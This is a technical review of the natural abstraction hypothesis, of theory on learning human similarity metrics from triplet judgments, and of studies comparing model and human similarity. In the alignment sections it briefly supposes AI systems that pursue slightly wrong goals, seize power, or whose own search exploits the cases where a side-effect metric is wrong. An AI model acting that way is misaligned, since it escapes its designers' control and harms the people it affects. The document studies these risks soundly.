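*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed Wentworth's earlier results and distinguished the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that redundant information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Wentworth's theorems mostly concerned the mathematical description, and none showed that training would make a system learn natural abstractions. The 2025 theorem goes further, because it applies to any learner whose latents satisfy mediation, but it doesn't show that trained networks have such latents.

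One gap they identified is that the theorems measure information but don't cover how a system encodes it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. If Bob's latent is Alice's latent scrambled by such a function, it contains the same information, but nobody could recover Alice's concept from it. Some hope that shared concepts would make AI systems easier to understand, but that requires a translation that people can carry out in practice.

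The results also depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position is enough to tell which side they are on, so this information is redundant. But the particles can also be described by their midpoint and the gap between them. Particles at 3 and 5 have the same gap as particles at −5 and −3, so only the midpoint shows which side they are on, and the information is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favors dividing the world by region. The critics were not fully persuaded, because describing many particles by their common center is also reasonable.

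Some of the early theorems applied only at infinite distance, so they left out most of what people care about. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to somebody a few feet away, but noise hides it from anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids this problem because it applies to any two parts of the world and tolerates small errors. However, Alice and Bob still have to divide the world into the same two parts.

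The early theorems also treated all redundant information as a single whole. The gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any mixture of them, such as the speed plus half the temperature. Chan, Lang and Jenner accept that people and machines may favor the separate quantities, but they found no theorem showing this. Which quantities a system stores matters for a human-concept distance with adjustable weights. A system that stores speed plus temperature and speed minus temperature has all the information, but no positive weights on those two numbers would make the distance ignore temperature.

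### Concepts that the data leave open

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a different objection years earlier. The researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building AI systems that valued what these machines recognized. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a system better than people at recognizing expressions would not make such an obvious mistake.

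Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling a tiny smiley face from a human smile is easy, but that this does not settle whether to count the smiley face as a smile. If the training data contain smiles, frowns, cats and boats, a concept that includes microscopic smiley faces fits them as well as one that doesn't, and a great many other concepts fit too. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept can include or exclude each picture, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No realistic amount of data could narrow these down to one, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which concepts the learner favors.

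Learners do not pick concepts at random, so the count does not show that a learner will choose badly. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about which concepts they favor. But a smiling person and a smile-shaped object could both be natural abstractions. A capable learner might have both concepts, and the training data would not show which one the designers meant.

Yudkowsky thinks people find it obvious whether something counts as a smile because they draw the boundary with their own purposes in mind. Someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though the smile is only paint. Likewise, a microscopic smiley face is close to a human smile in shape but very far from one for someone who cares whether anybody is happy.

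New technology can also create cases that an existing concept does not settle. Sotala gives the example of land ownership, which did not have to specify a height until airplanes began to fly over people's property. Courts and lawmakers then had to decide how far up ownership went. A learner trained on every earlier land dispute could have predicted all of those outcomes correctly and still failed to predict this decision.

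### Which concepts to expect

Yudkowsky later claimed, much more broadly, that an AI does not think in human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) quotes this claim, which is item 33 in Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. Wentworth guessed that it was the main source of their disagreement. If it were true in an extreme form, nobody could translate human instructions faithfully into the AI's concepts, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He put the chance that Yudkowsky was basically right at about 10–20%.

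Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones on purely predictive matters, and would not be surprised to find that it had thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap on actions and affordances (what one can do with things), and the least on reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. He argued that easiness is not a feature of the environment, and that an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might instead classify problems by how well seven types of methods work on them.

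In a list from the same discussion, "appealing" is reflective, but "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" are not. One commenter objected to the classification of "marriage", because a priest and a court can disagree about whether two people were ever married. The boundary of that concept depends on how much weight one gives to religion and to law. Whether a concept is reflective is probably a matter of degree.

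Similarity seems to be such a concept, since Tversky's experiments suggest that it depends on which features people find salient. A system might therefore learn dimensions such as size and animacy because they help it predict the world, without learning how much weight people give them. If Yudkowsky's division is right, we should expect more agreement about the dimensions of a human-concept distance than about the distance itself.

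*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, a research fellow's paper, argues that perceptual concepts such as dogs and tables will probably stay recognizable as AI systems improve, because there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people use. It argues that theoretical concepts are more likely to become alien, since people keep replacing their theories of physics. The same goes for concepts that serve a specialized purpose, such as the pawn in chess, which nobody would invent without the game.

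Yudkowsky gives electrons as an example of a concept that AIs and humans will likely share, but they are among the theoretical concepts that the paper expects to diverge. Both could be right at different times, since an AI may start with something like human physics and later find a better theory.

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that systems share abstractions because they have similar senses, limits and goals, not because the world favors certain abstractions. To illustrate the role of goals, it imagines a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid and can switch each pixel between black and white. One system earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the inner 4-by-4 square black. If both must use short programs, the first would probably learn to distinguish the halves, and the second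 to distinguish the rim from the center.

These systems would disagree on an odd-one-out triplet made up of the top left corner, the bottom right corner, and the pixel in the third row and third column. The first system would pick the bottom right corner, because the other two are in the top half. The second would pick the pixel in the third row, because the other two are on the rim. The systems have the same data and the same limits, so only their goals can explain the difference.

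A defender of the hypothesis replied that natural abstractions should appear in systems with general abilities, and that a narrow system may learn only a few of them. If capable, general systems with different goals failed to converge, that would refute the hypothesis. The defender also denied that convergence requires similar senses. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Similarly, a system playing many different games on the grid would benefit from tracking rows and columns, from which it could work out both the halves and the rim.

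This reply reconciles the hypothesis with the pixel game, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on narrow systems. It also doesn't determine the weights. Two general systems could both track rows and columns and still give different answers on the triplet, because each gives more weight to a different grouping.

### Systems that model people

Even if a concept depends on human internals, a system may need that concept to predict humans. One commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post argued that any efficient model of something that strongly affects people, or that people strongly affect, will represent human values fairly explicitly. The commenter reasoned that people act enough like agents with goals that modeling the goals is more efficient than memorizing the behavior. The same argument applies to similarity. A system that learns from human text has to predict which comparisons people will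 make and which they will find strange, and learning what people find salient helps it do that.

Another commenter objected that what people say they value often differs from what their choices reveal. The first commenter replied that a good predictor would represent both, since people's statements about themselves also affect what they do. Knowing the right answer to a math problem helps predict the mistakes students will make on it. Likewise, a clear idea of the ideals people are trying to describe may make it easier to predict their attempts to describe them.

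If this is right, a system that predicts human judgments might contain the intended distance as one part and a model of human error as another. Designers who could find the distance could then use it separately. But the analogy assumes that similarity judgments have a right answer, as most math problems do. There may be only a range of reasonable answers, and a system could predict people's judgments well without representing any of them as mistakes.

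A system may also represent a concept without acting on it. The commenter who expected AI systems to represent human values saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble them. Another commenter compared such a system to an actor who can play a serial killer convincingly without wanting to kill. A system could use one distance to predict what people will say and another to plan its actions. In that case, asking it for similarity judgments would test only the distance it uses for prediction.

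About a year and a half after Yudkowsky's comment, Wentworth agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" internally as people do, even if it needed the concept to model people. He thought designers could still use such concepts if they did not expect the AI to care about them. He also wanted to use strong AI mainly for science and engineering, which should require few reflective concepts. This reduces the problem for an AI that designs materials, but not for one that must judge which side effects people would consider large.

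Yudkowsky had guessed that he and Wentworth disagreed more about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even when the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he did not expect ordinary training to do so either. So even the leading defender of natural abstractions does not think that learning the right concepts is enough to make an AI reliably pursue what its builders choose.

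### How closely the concepts must match

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks AI systems will probably have somewhat alien motivations, but that this need not be fatal. He points out that current systems start their training on vast amounts of human writing, so they need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because people had no such concept until recently. Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand honesty without being moved by it, but he thinks its motivations are more likely to involve honesty if the concept is available early.

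How human these motivations must be depends on the AI's job. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would produce a nearly worthless world. He would rather build systems that follow instructions safely and refuse to seize power. Such a system needs to reject dangerous options in the situations it actually meets, and it could do so for strange reasons. He compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough for practical use even though it misclassifies some altered pictures that would not fool people. But he says strange motivations make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and relying on them in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous.

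This tolerance applies to some uses of a human-concept distance. A distance used only to sort photographs can be wrong about rare pictures without much harm. But when an AI uses the distance to keep its side effects small, its own search may lead it to the cases where the distance is wrong. Carlsmith's argument is more reassuring if the AI also refuses certain actions outright, however small their measured side effects.

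## Mathematical results on what similarity judgments can determine

A system that learns to predict the world may acquire the dimensions people use without the weights people give them. Designers could try to learn those weights from people's similarity judgments. Mathematicians have worked out how many judgments this takes and what no number of judgments can determine.

### Learning a metric from triplets

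Suppose each thing already has a description x, which is a list of p numbers such as its size, its color or the outputs of a vision model. A common way to learn a distance is to keep the descriptions fixed and look for a matrix M in

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

With two features, the squared distance between x and y is m₁₁Δ₁² + 2m₁₂Δ₁Δ₂ + m₂₂Δ₂², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between x and y on each feature. The entries m₁₁ and m₂₂ of M weight the squared differences, and m₁₂ weights the product of the two differences. M must never give a negative squared distance.

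The combining entry solves the problem of the rotating gear, where a system stores u = speed + temperature and v = speed − temperature but the distance should ignore temperature. Setting every entry of M to 1/4 gives a squared distance of (Δu + Δv)²/4, which equals the squared difference in speed because u + v is twice the speed.

The training data are answers to questions of the form "Is i closer to j or to k?" An odd-one-out choice supplies two such answers. Someone who picks the truck from a dog, a fish and a truck implies that the dog is closer to the fish than to the truck, and that the fish is closer to the dog than to the truck. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, analyze several loss functions, which measure how badly M fits the answers. If a person judges i to be closer to j, the logistic loss is

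ln(1 + exp(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))

If the squared distance from the dog to the fish is 1 and from the dog to the truck is 3, the loss for the judgment "closer to the fish" is 0.13. If the distances are swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss by adjusting only M, so if the descriptions leave out whether an animal is alive, training cannot make the distance depend on it.

The same method works for items without descriptions. It then learns a position for each item, as Shepard did with multidimensional scaling.

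### How many answers it takes

There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 possible questions about n items, or about 3.2 billion for the 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out data described earlier. But the positions of n items in d dimensions are only nd numbers, so far fewer answers should be enough. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, proved a bound for questions chosen uniformly at random and answers with independent noise. On new questions, the learned positions have a higher expected loss than the best possible positions, but by an amount that is at most roughly proportional to

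√(d n ln n / |S|)

where |S| is the number of answers. Halving this bound takes four times as many answers. For 1,854 objects in, say, 50 dimensions, d n ln n is about 700,000. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites this bound in connection with the same human data, where 1.46 million answers were enough to come close to the noise ceiling. The numbers are of similar size, but this is weak support for the theory because the formula leaves out a constant.

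In *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that questions are uniformly random. They proved that, for a fixed error rate, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to nd, or to n² if d is larger than n. Each answer depends on the sign of a quadratic expression in the nd coordinates, and a limited number of coordinates can produce only a limited number of sign patterns, so an embedding that fits many more than nd answers is unlikely to do so by luck. An arbitrary distance, with a separate number for every pair, always requires about n² answers.

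Fewer answers can be enough if every question is clear-cut, meaning that the farther item is more than 1 + α times as far away as the nearer one. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* that about n/α² answers are then enough, whatever the dimension. Their proof projects all the items onto a random line, which gets slightly more than half of the clear-cut answers right. With α = 0.1, the bound is on the order of 100n, which is lower than nd only if there are more than about 100 dimensions.

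These results concern a fixed set of items, so they give no position for a new object. Learning M avoids this problem because M applies to anything with a description. According to the 2017 paper by Jain and colleagues, learning M takes roughly dp answers if the features vary equally in all directions, where p is the number of features and d is now the number of independent combinations of features that M uses. With 1,000 features and 50 combinations, that is on the order of 50,000 answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Knowing that only a few of the original features matter does not reduce the number much in the worst case. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) extends the theory to a class of nonlinear distances.

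All these guarantees are that, with high probability, the learned distance will make few errors on new questions from the same source as the training questions. If no distance of the chosen kind fits people's judgments, as Tversky's experiments suggest, the learned distance is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best distance of that kind.

The guarantees also assume that the learner finds a good fit, which may be hard to do. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, it is computationally hard to distinguish a set of answers that some embedding fits almost perfectly from a set on which no embedding does much better than a coin flip. This is probably not the main obstacle in practice, since Arvanitakis and colleagues cite a survey in which popular methods usually fit their training answers almost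 perfectly.

### When answers determine distances

A system can correctly answer every question about which things are more similar and still have the wrong distances. For example, if a dog is at 0 on a line, a fish at 1 and a truck at 3, the truck is twice as far from the fish as the dog is. Moving the truck to 30 makes it 29 times as far, but all the answers stay the same.

Triplets can determine at most the shape of a configuration, because rotating, reflecting, shifting or rescaling it preserves the order of all distances. In 2014 Matthäus Kleindessner and Ulrike von Luxburg proved that, in the limit of many items, the order of all pairwise distances determines everything except these four changes. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some theory for ordinal embedding*, extended this to triplets. As *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) explains,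 the items in a finite set can still move slightly without changing any answer, but the possible error shrinks to zero as the number of items grows. In the limit, a system that gives all the right answers therefore has distance agreement with people, assuming that people's judgments come from such a configuration.

Arias-Castro's theorem also assumes that the items fill a connected region. Suppose instead that all animals lie between 0 and 1 on a line, and all vehicles between 10 and 11. Moving every vehicle 90 units farther out changes no answer about which of two pairs is more similar, even if people compare every pair with every other pair. Items in between, such as a horse-drawn cart, help determine the size of the gap. If there are too few of them, a distance used to limit side effects could order all changes correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how much worse a very large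 change is than a small one.

How often people disagree provides further information about the distances. The 2016 paper by Jain and colleagues assumes a known rule that links distances to the probability of each answer. If that rule is logistic and 73% of people say that a dog is closer to a fish than to a truck, the two squared distances differ by 1, and if 88% say so, they differ by 2.

Differences between squared distances do not fully determine the distances, because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the differences unchanged. But the constant affects whether the items fit into d dimensions. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Adding 1 gives 2, 5 and 10, which no three points on a line can have, because the two shorter distances would have to add up to the longest, and √2 + √5 is about 3.65 while √10 is about 3.16.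 Jain and colleagues proved that the distances are fully determined if there are more than d + 2 items.

This depends heavily on the rule. If people split 73 to 27 because they hold different but clear views, the calculation would turn their disagreement into a distance that none of them has.

### Models with the same outputs

Similarity questions reveal only a little about a model. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, determined how much all of a model's outputs would reveal, for a family that includes many classifiers and language models. A model in this family computes a list of m numbers f(x) for each input x and another list g(y) for each possible output y. It gives each y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

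Suppose two such models give identical probabilities for every input and output. For any two outputs a and b,

ln(P(a | x) / P(b | x)) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b))

so this dot product must also be the same in both models. With m pairs of outputs whose differences g(a) − g(b) are linearly independent, there are m equations, which give one model's f(x) as a fixed linear function of the other's. This requires at least m + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily meet that condition, because they choose among tens of thousands of word fragments but typically have only thousands of numbers in f(x).

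A linear relation need not preserve distances. Suppose one model stores how animal-like a thing is and how much road surrounds it, with dog at (3, 2), fish at (2, 0) and truck at (0, 3). Another model multiplies the road number by 10 and divides the matching entry of every g(y) by 10, so the two models' outputs are identical. In the first model, the dog is 2.2 from the fish and 3.2 from the truck. In the second, those distances are 20 and 10, so the dog's nearest neighbor changes from the fish to the truck and the models lack neighbor agreement.

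Learning M can remove this difference. A weight of 1/100 on the second model's squared road difference restores the first model's distances exactly, and for any invertible linear relation there is a matrix that does the same. Identical outputs therefore guarantee that the same family of metrics can be learned from either model, but not that either model already uses the right one. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) also points out that the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true quantities behind the data, so both models could share the same mistake.

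Separately trained models never have exactly identical outputs, and the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when the outputs are only close. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) measures this closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of probabilities are. The KL divergence gives little weight to outputs to which a model gives very low probability.

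Nielsen and colleagues construct a model that places the labels around a circle, with each picture close to its own label. A second model has the labels in a different order, and the pictures move with them. If the label vectors g(y) are long, both models give nearly 100% probability to the correct label, so the order of the labels barely affects the divergence between the models' predictions. When they increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a similarity score that is 1 for linearly related representations stayed at or below 0.001.

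Two trained image classifiers with only two numbers per representation had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the classes differently. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one, and between automobiles and horses in the other. This shows that models with nearly equal performance can place different classes next to each other. However, two numbers are very few, and the divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their outputs were not really close. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

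Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that if two models are close in their logits, the scores they compute before turning them into probabilities, their representations must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the difference in logits, but the bound multiplies the divergence by 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any output. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

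They tested this by training "student" models to imitate a "teacher". On a simple artificial task, all the students matched the teacher's 99.9% accuracy, but the similarity score was 0.58 for students that imitated the teacher's probabilities using the KL divergence and 0.999 for those that imitated its logits. On pictures of birds, the KL students learned to name the species, but a linear formula could barely beat chance at reading attributes such as crest color from their representations, even though the teacher's representations contained these attributes. This suggests a model trained to match only people's most common odd-one-out choice could miss much of their similarity structure, because the rarer choices also carry information.

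### Which differences count

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the claim "two models have the same representation" is incomplete unless one specifies which transformations count as leaving a representation the same. The theorems above correspond to three choices of these transformations.

| Transformations that do not count as a difference | What they preserve | Evidence that can narrow a representation down this far |
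|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection and shift | All distances | Triplets with a known rule linking distance to disagreement |
| The same, and a change of scale | Ratios of distances and nearest neighbors | Triplets for many items that fill a connected region |
| Any invertible linear map and shift | Straight lines, and whatever a linear formula can read from the representation | Identical output probabilities |

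A human-concept distance needs at least the second row. If every invertible linear map is allowed, the claim that two models match can be empty, because given 1,000 pictures and at least 1,000 numbers per representation, some linear map will almost always turn one model's representations of these pictures into the other's exactly, even if the models have nothing in common. Measures of agreement between networks differ in which of these transformations they are unaffected by.

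One objection is that designers use one particular network, which has definite distances. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that those distances can be attributed only to one training run until someone shows that other runs produce them too. Distances from a single run may be enough for designers who test and deploy the same network.

They also argue that whether two models count as the same depends on the inputs used to compare them. Two models can have the same neighbors on one collection of pictures and different neighbors on other inputs. This limitation applies to learned metrics too.

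### Shape and background

Suppose designers want metric A, which compares things by shape, but the system may have learned metric B, which compares only backgrounds. In the sample, every animal stands on grass and every vehicle on a road. Describe each photograph by two numbers, with (0, 0) for an animal on grass and (1, 1) for a vehicle on a road. The two numbers are always equal, so the difference between two photographs is the same number Δ on both features, and the formula for the learned metric becomes

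d² = (m₁₁ + 2m₁₂ + m₂₂)Δ²

The data can reveal at most the sum in parentheses. Suppose metric A has m₁₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, while metric B has m₂₂ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. Both give the same sum, so they fit the data equally well however many answers people give. The 2017 paper by Jain and colleagues has a theorem on recovering M itself, but it applies only when no feature is a fixed combination of the others, which is not the case here.

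A dog on a road is (0, 1). Under metric A it is identical to a dog on grass, and under metric B it is identical to a truck on a road.

Suppose a tester who has not thought of backgrounds compares the system with metric A on 3,000 random triplets and finds no disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1% for the distribution the triplets came from.

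However, a million cases from the same distribution may still include 1,000 disagreements that a search could select. If the system picks the case with the smallest measured side effect out of N random ones, the chance that it picks a disagreement can be as high as N times the disagreement rate. At a rate of one in 1,000, that is 1% for N = 10 and 100% for N = 1,000, at which point the test no longer guarantees anything. To keep the same guarantee, the number of test triplets has to grow in proportion to N. For example, a tester would need about 3 million triplets without a disagreement to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

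Real tests are weaker, because the tester has people's noisy answers instead of metric A. Suppose a perfect system would match two-thirds of the answers, about the noise ceiling for the human triplets described earlier. With 3,000 answers, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. A system that is wrong on 0.1% of triplets might score only 0.05 points lower than a perfect one, which is too little to detect. Asking many people about each triplet would reduce the noise, but would require many times as many answers.

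If the distribution changes, the bound may be uninformative. If dogs on roads are absent from the sample but common in a city, for example, the two metrics would often disagree there. The tester can still bound the rate of disagreement if the change is limited. If no case becomes more than ten times as likely as before, the rate is at most 1%. But no such limit exists for cases that the original distribution never produced.

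### Assumptions that would give a guarantee

Restricting the distances that the system could have learned is one way to extend agreement beyond the sample. Enough triplets determine M up to scale if both the learned and the intended metric have the form with M and the features vary independently enough. The system will then also be right about dogs on roads. A small share of unusual photographs may be sufficient. If 1 in 100 shows an animal on a road or a vehicle on grass, about 90 of 3,000 random triplets contain at least one, and many of those would distinguish metric A from metric B.

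This assumption is reasonable for a small set of known features and a fixed context. It is less plausible when a neural network computes the features, because the guarantee covers M but not the network, which may compute the wrong features for an unusual picture. If training changes the whole network, the restriction mostly disappears. Alon and colleagues note that applying this kind of theory directly to neural networks gives bounds that guarantee nothing, because modern networks can fit so many different functions. Their own result avoids this problem by counting only the final positions of n items, so it does not cover new items.

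One could also assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases in which designers will use the system. This may be nearly true for a program that sorts photographs from a stable source. It is false for an AI system that searches for actions, because the cases that come up depend on the search, which the metric guides. Designers could run the search and have people judge a random sample of the actions it finds. That would give a valid bound for the metric and search they tested, but retraining the metric on the mistakes would change what the search finds next.

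A third assumption is smoothness, meaning that neither the learned nor the intended distance changes by more than L when a description changes by one unit. If the system is correct on one case, its error on any case within r of that case is then at most 2Lr. This bound holds for every nearby case, including those a search would pick, so it is the kind of guarantee the alignment proposals need.

Testing a case near every possible one is difficult. With ten features that range from 0 to 1, a grid with ten values per feature has ten billion points, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Researchers can build networks whose learned distance provably changes slowly with the pixels, but the intended distance may change quickly. As with the dog-like cat, a little noise can change which animal people see in a picture. The intended distance might change slowly with properties people care about,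 such as shape and animacy, but the guarantee would then require the system to work out those properties correctly from the pixels.

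## Comparisons of existing models with human similarity judgments

Many machine learning models learn to classify pictures or predict text without training on human similarity judgments. Researchers have tested these models and people on the same items to find out how closely the models' similarities match people's judgments, and what the match depends on.

### Training data, objective and size

In the best-known early comparison, *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) tested a wide range of vision models on people's odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 THINGS objects described earlier. The noise ceiling was only about 67% because, while some triplets have an obvious answer (a cat, a dog and a candelabra), others do not (a knife, a table and a candelabra).

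Models that were better at classification agreed only slightly more with people's similarity judgments. Across all the models, agreement with people had a correlation of only 0.099 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what a photograph shows. ImageNet accuracy did predict success on triplets built from a ready-made list of broad categories. The better classifiers could therefore do the task, but they did not weight differences between objects as people do.

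The training objective and training data affected how closely models matched human similarity judgments, while model size and architecture made little difference. Models trained on captioned pictures, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, matched the judgments substantially better. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that larger scale alone was unlikely to produce human-like concepts.

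Existing models usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why one matches human similarity judgments better than another. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, isolated the effect of the training objective by comparing two networks with the same architecture, training pictures and random starting values. One learned to output category labels, and the other learned to output a language model's embedding of the picture's caption. In separate sessions, 63 people arranged 100 photographs of scenes, and then captions, on a screen so that similar scenes were close together. From the fourth layer onward, the caption network matched people's arrangements of both photographs and captions better than the label network did. It also outperformed DINOv2, a more modern vision model that learns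 from pictures alone.

Labels probably do worse because they contain no information about which categories are alike. If the labels for dog, fish and truck are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all three are equally far apart. Caption embeddings put similar scenes close together, but they come from a model of human writing, so the caption network learned about human similarity indirectly. Simkova and colleagues weighted the participants to fit each network as well as possible before testing the fit on other pictures. This could overstate the fit of a network that resembles only some people, although they did this for both networks.

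The amount of training data seems to matter most for simple shapes. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) used shapes because earlier networks had represented them quite differently from people. On 11 four-sided figures, from a square to irregular ones, the best networks' dissimilarities correlated with people's at nearly 0.9, against a ceiling of 0.99. A hand-written model that lists properties such as right angles and parallel sides reached 0.68.

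The networks did worse on a set of 68 more varied shapes. The test was whether people took longer to find a shape among five distractors when the network rated the distractors as similar to it. The best network's similarity ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with people's search times, against a ceiling of 0.90. The correlation rose to 0.71 when Pajot and colleagues added the length of the shortest program that draws the shape, so people are sensitive to some regularity that the network doesn't capture.

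A third test used photographs, line drawings and minimal figures of the same 24 things. The minimal figure of a fish, for example, was an ellipse and a triangle. Pajot and colleagues ranked the pictures in one style by their distance from a picture in another. A perfect system would always rank the matching picture first, and they assumed that people would do this. The best network gave the match an average rank of 2.2.

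In the first two tests, the size of the training set was by far the best predictor of agreement with people. In the third, the training method mattered more. The number of parameters made no clear difference in any of them, which fits the 2023 result. But larger training sets are usually more varied, and these comparisons can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. The scores for shapes are somewhat inflated, because Pajot and colleagues used whichever layer of each network agreed best with people.

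### The same choices for different reasons

An overall score does not explain why a model agrees with people. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* looked for the reasons by using the same odd-one-out task for people and a network. The human data were 4.7 million choices over the 1,854 THINGS objects. The network was VGG-16, an older image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The researchers computed its choices for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

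They then fitted one embedding to the human choices and another to the network's. In both, every object has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects depends on the sum, across dimensions, of the products of their scores. The fitting procedure favors scores of zero, so a typical object scores above zero on only a few dimensions. Since no score is negative, one dimension can't cancel out another, and people can try to name a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The procedure started with 150 dimensions and dropped those on which almost no object scored above zero, leaving 68 for people and 70 for the network.

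The two embeddings were about the same size, but their dimensions differed in kind. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as semantic, visual, mixed or unclear. For example, dimensions for food or technology are semantic, while those for round or green things are visual. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, but the network relied much more on visual and mixed ones. The raters found the same bias in four other networks. It was weaker but still present in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

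Many of the network's dimensions nevertheless seemed to have a clear meaning, and three checks supported this. Heat maps showed that a dimension responded to the relevant part of a picture. Pictures generated to score as high as possible on a dimension had the property people had named. Altering an object's color, shape or background also changed the scores largely as expected.

Direct comparison with the human dimensions, however, showed differences. The researchers matched each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most, and found correlations of up to 0.80. They then looked for pictures that scored high on one and low on the other. In one pair of dimensions, which seemed to stand for animals, the human dimension was consistently high for animals, but the network's was very low for some of them and high for cages, mesh and various natural objects. In another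 pair, which seemed to stand for string, the network's dimension included things that were not like string, perhaps because it responded to their thin, curvy shape.

The earlier checks could easily miss this. Suppose a dimension responds to fine, repeated texture. If its highest-scoring photographs show furry and scaly animals, people will call it the animal dimension, and a picture generated to maximize it may well look like an animal. The error shows up only in cases such as a smooth animal with a low score or a wire cage with a high one. Finding such cases requires an independent measure of which pictures show animals, which the human embedding provided here.

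Such differences do not always change the network's choices. The researchers removed one dimension at a time from each embedding and measured how much each removal changed the probability of the choice. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and the network chose the same odd one out even though their choices depended on different dimensions.

Similarities computed from the human and VGG-16 embeddings had a correlation of 0.55. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of this agreement, so it did not come from just a few good matches. VGG-16 therefore learned much of the human similarity structure, but its dimensions only approximate the human ones.

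### Language models and multimodal models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, got a more favorable result with the same objects. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgments from language models and from multimodal models, which also accept pictures, and derived 66-dimensional embeddings from them. The embeddings were stable and interpretable, grouped objects by meaning much as people do, and resembled activity patterns in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

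*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, both now several generations old. Xinhua (2025) reported that the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with human choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations learned from text alone can also predict human judgments.

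These results are evidence that human-like similarities can arise without training on similarity judgments. But the interpretable dimensions are weaker evidence than they seem, because VGG-16 had them too. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as "not identical" to human ones.

The methods also differ, since the choices for VGG-16 came from its internal representations, whereas Du and colleagues used the models' own judgments. A language model could therefore be predicting human judgments, giving answers that do not reflect the distances it uses for other tasks.

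Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, studied which properties of a language model are associated with human-like answers. They asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, using a set of 128 objects, and fitted an embedding to each model's answers. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled each embedding to fit the human one, and measured how much of the variation in the human positions it explained. This test is fairly strict because these changes preserve the ratios between distances.

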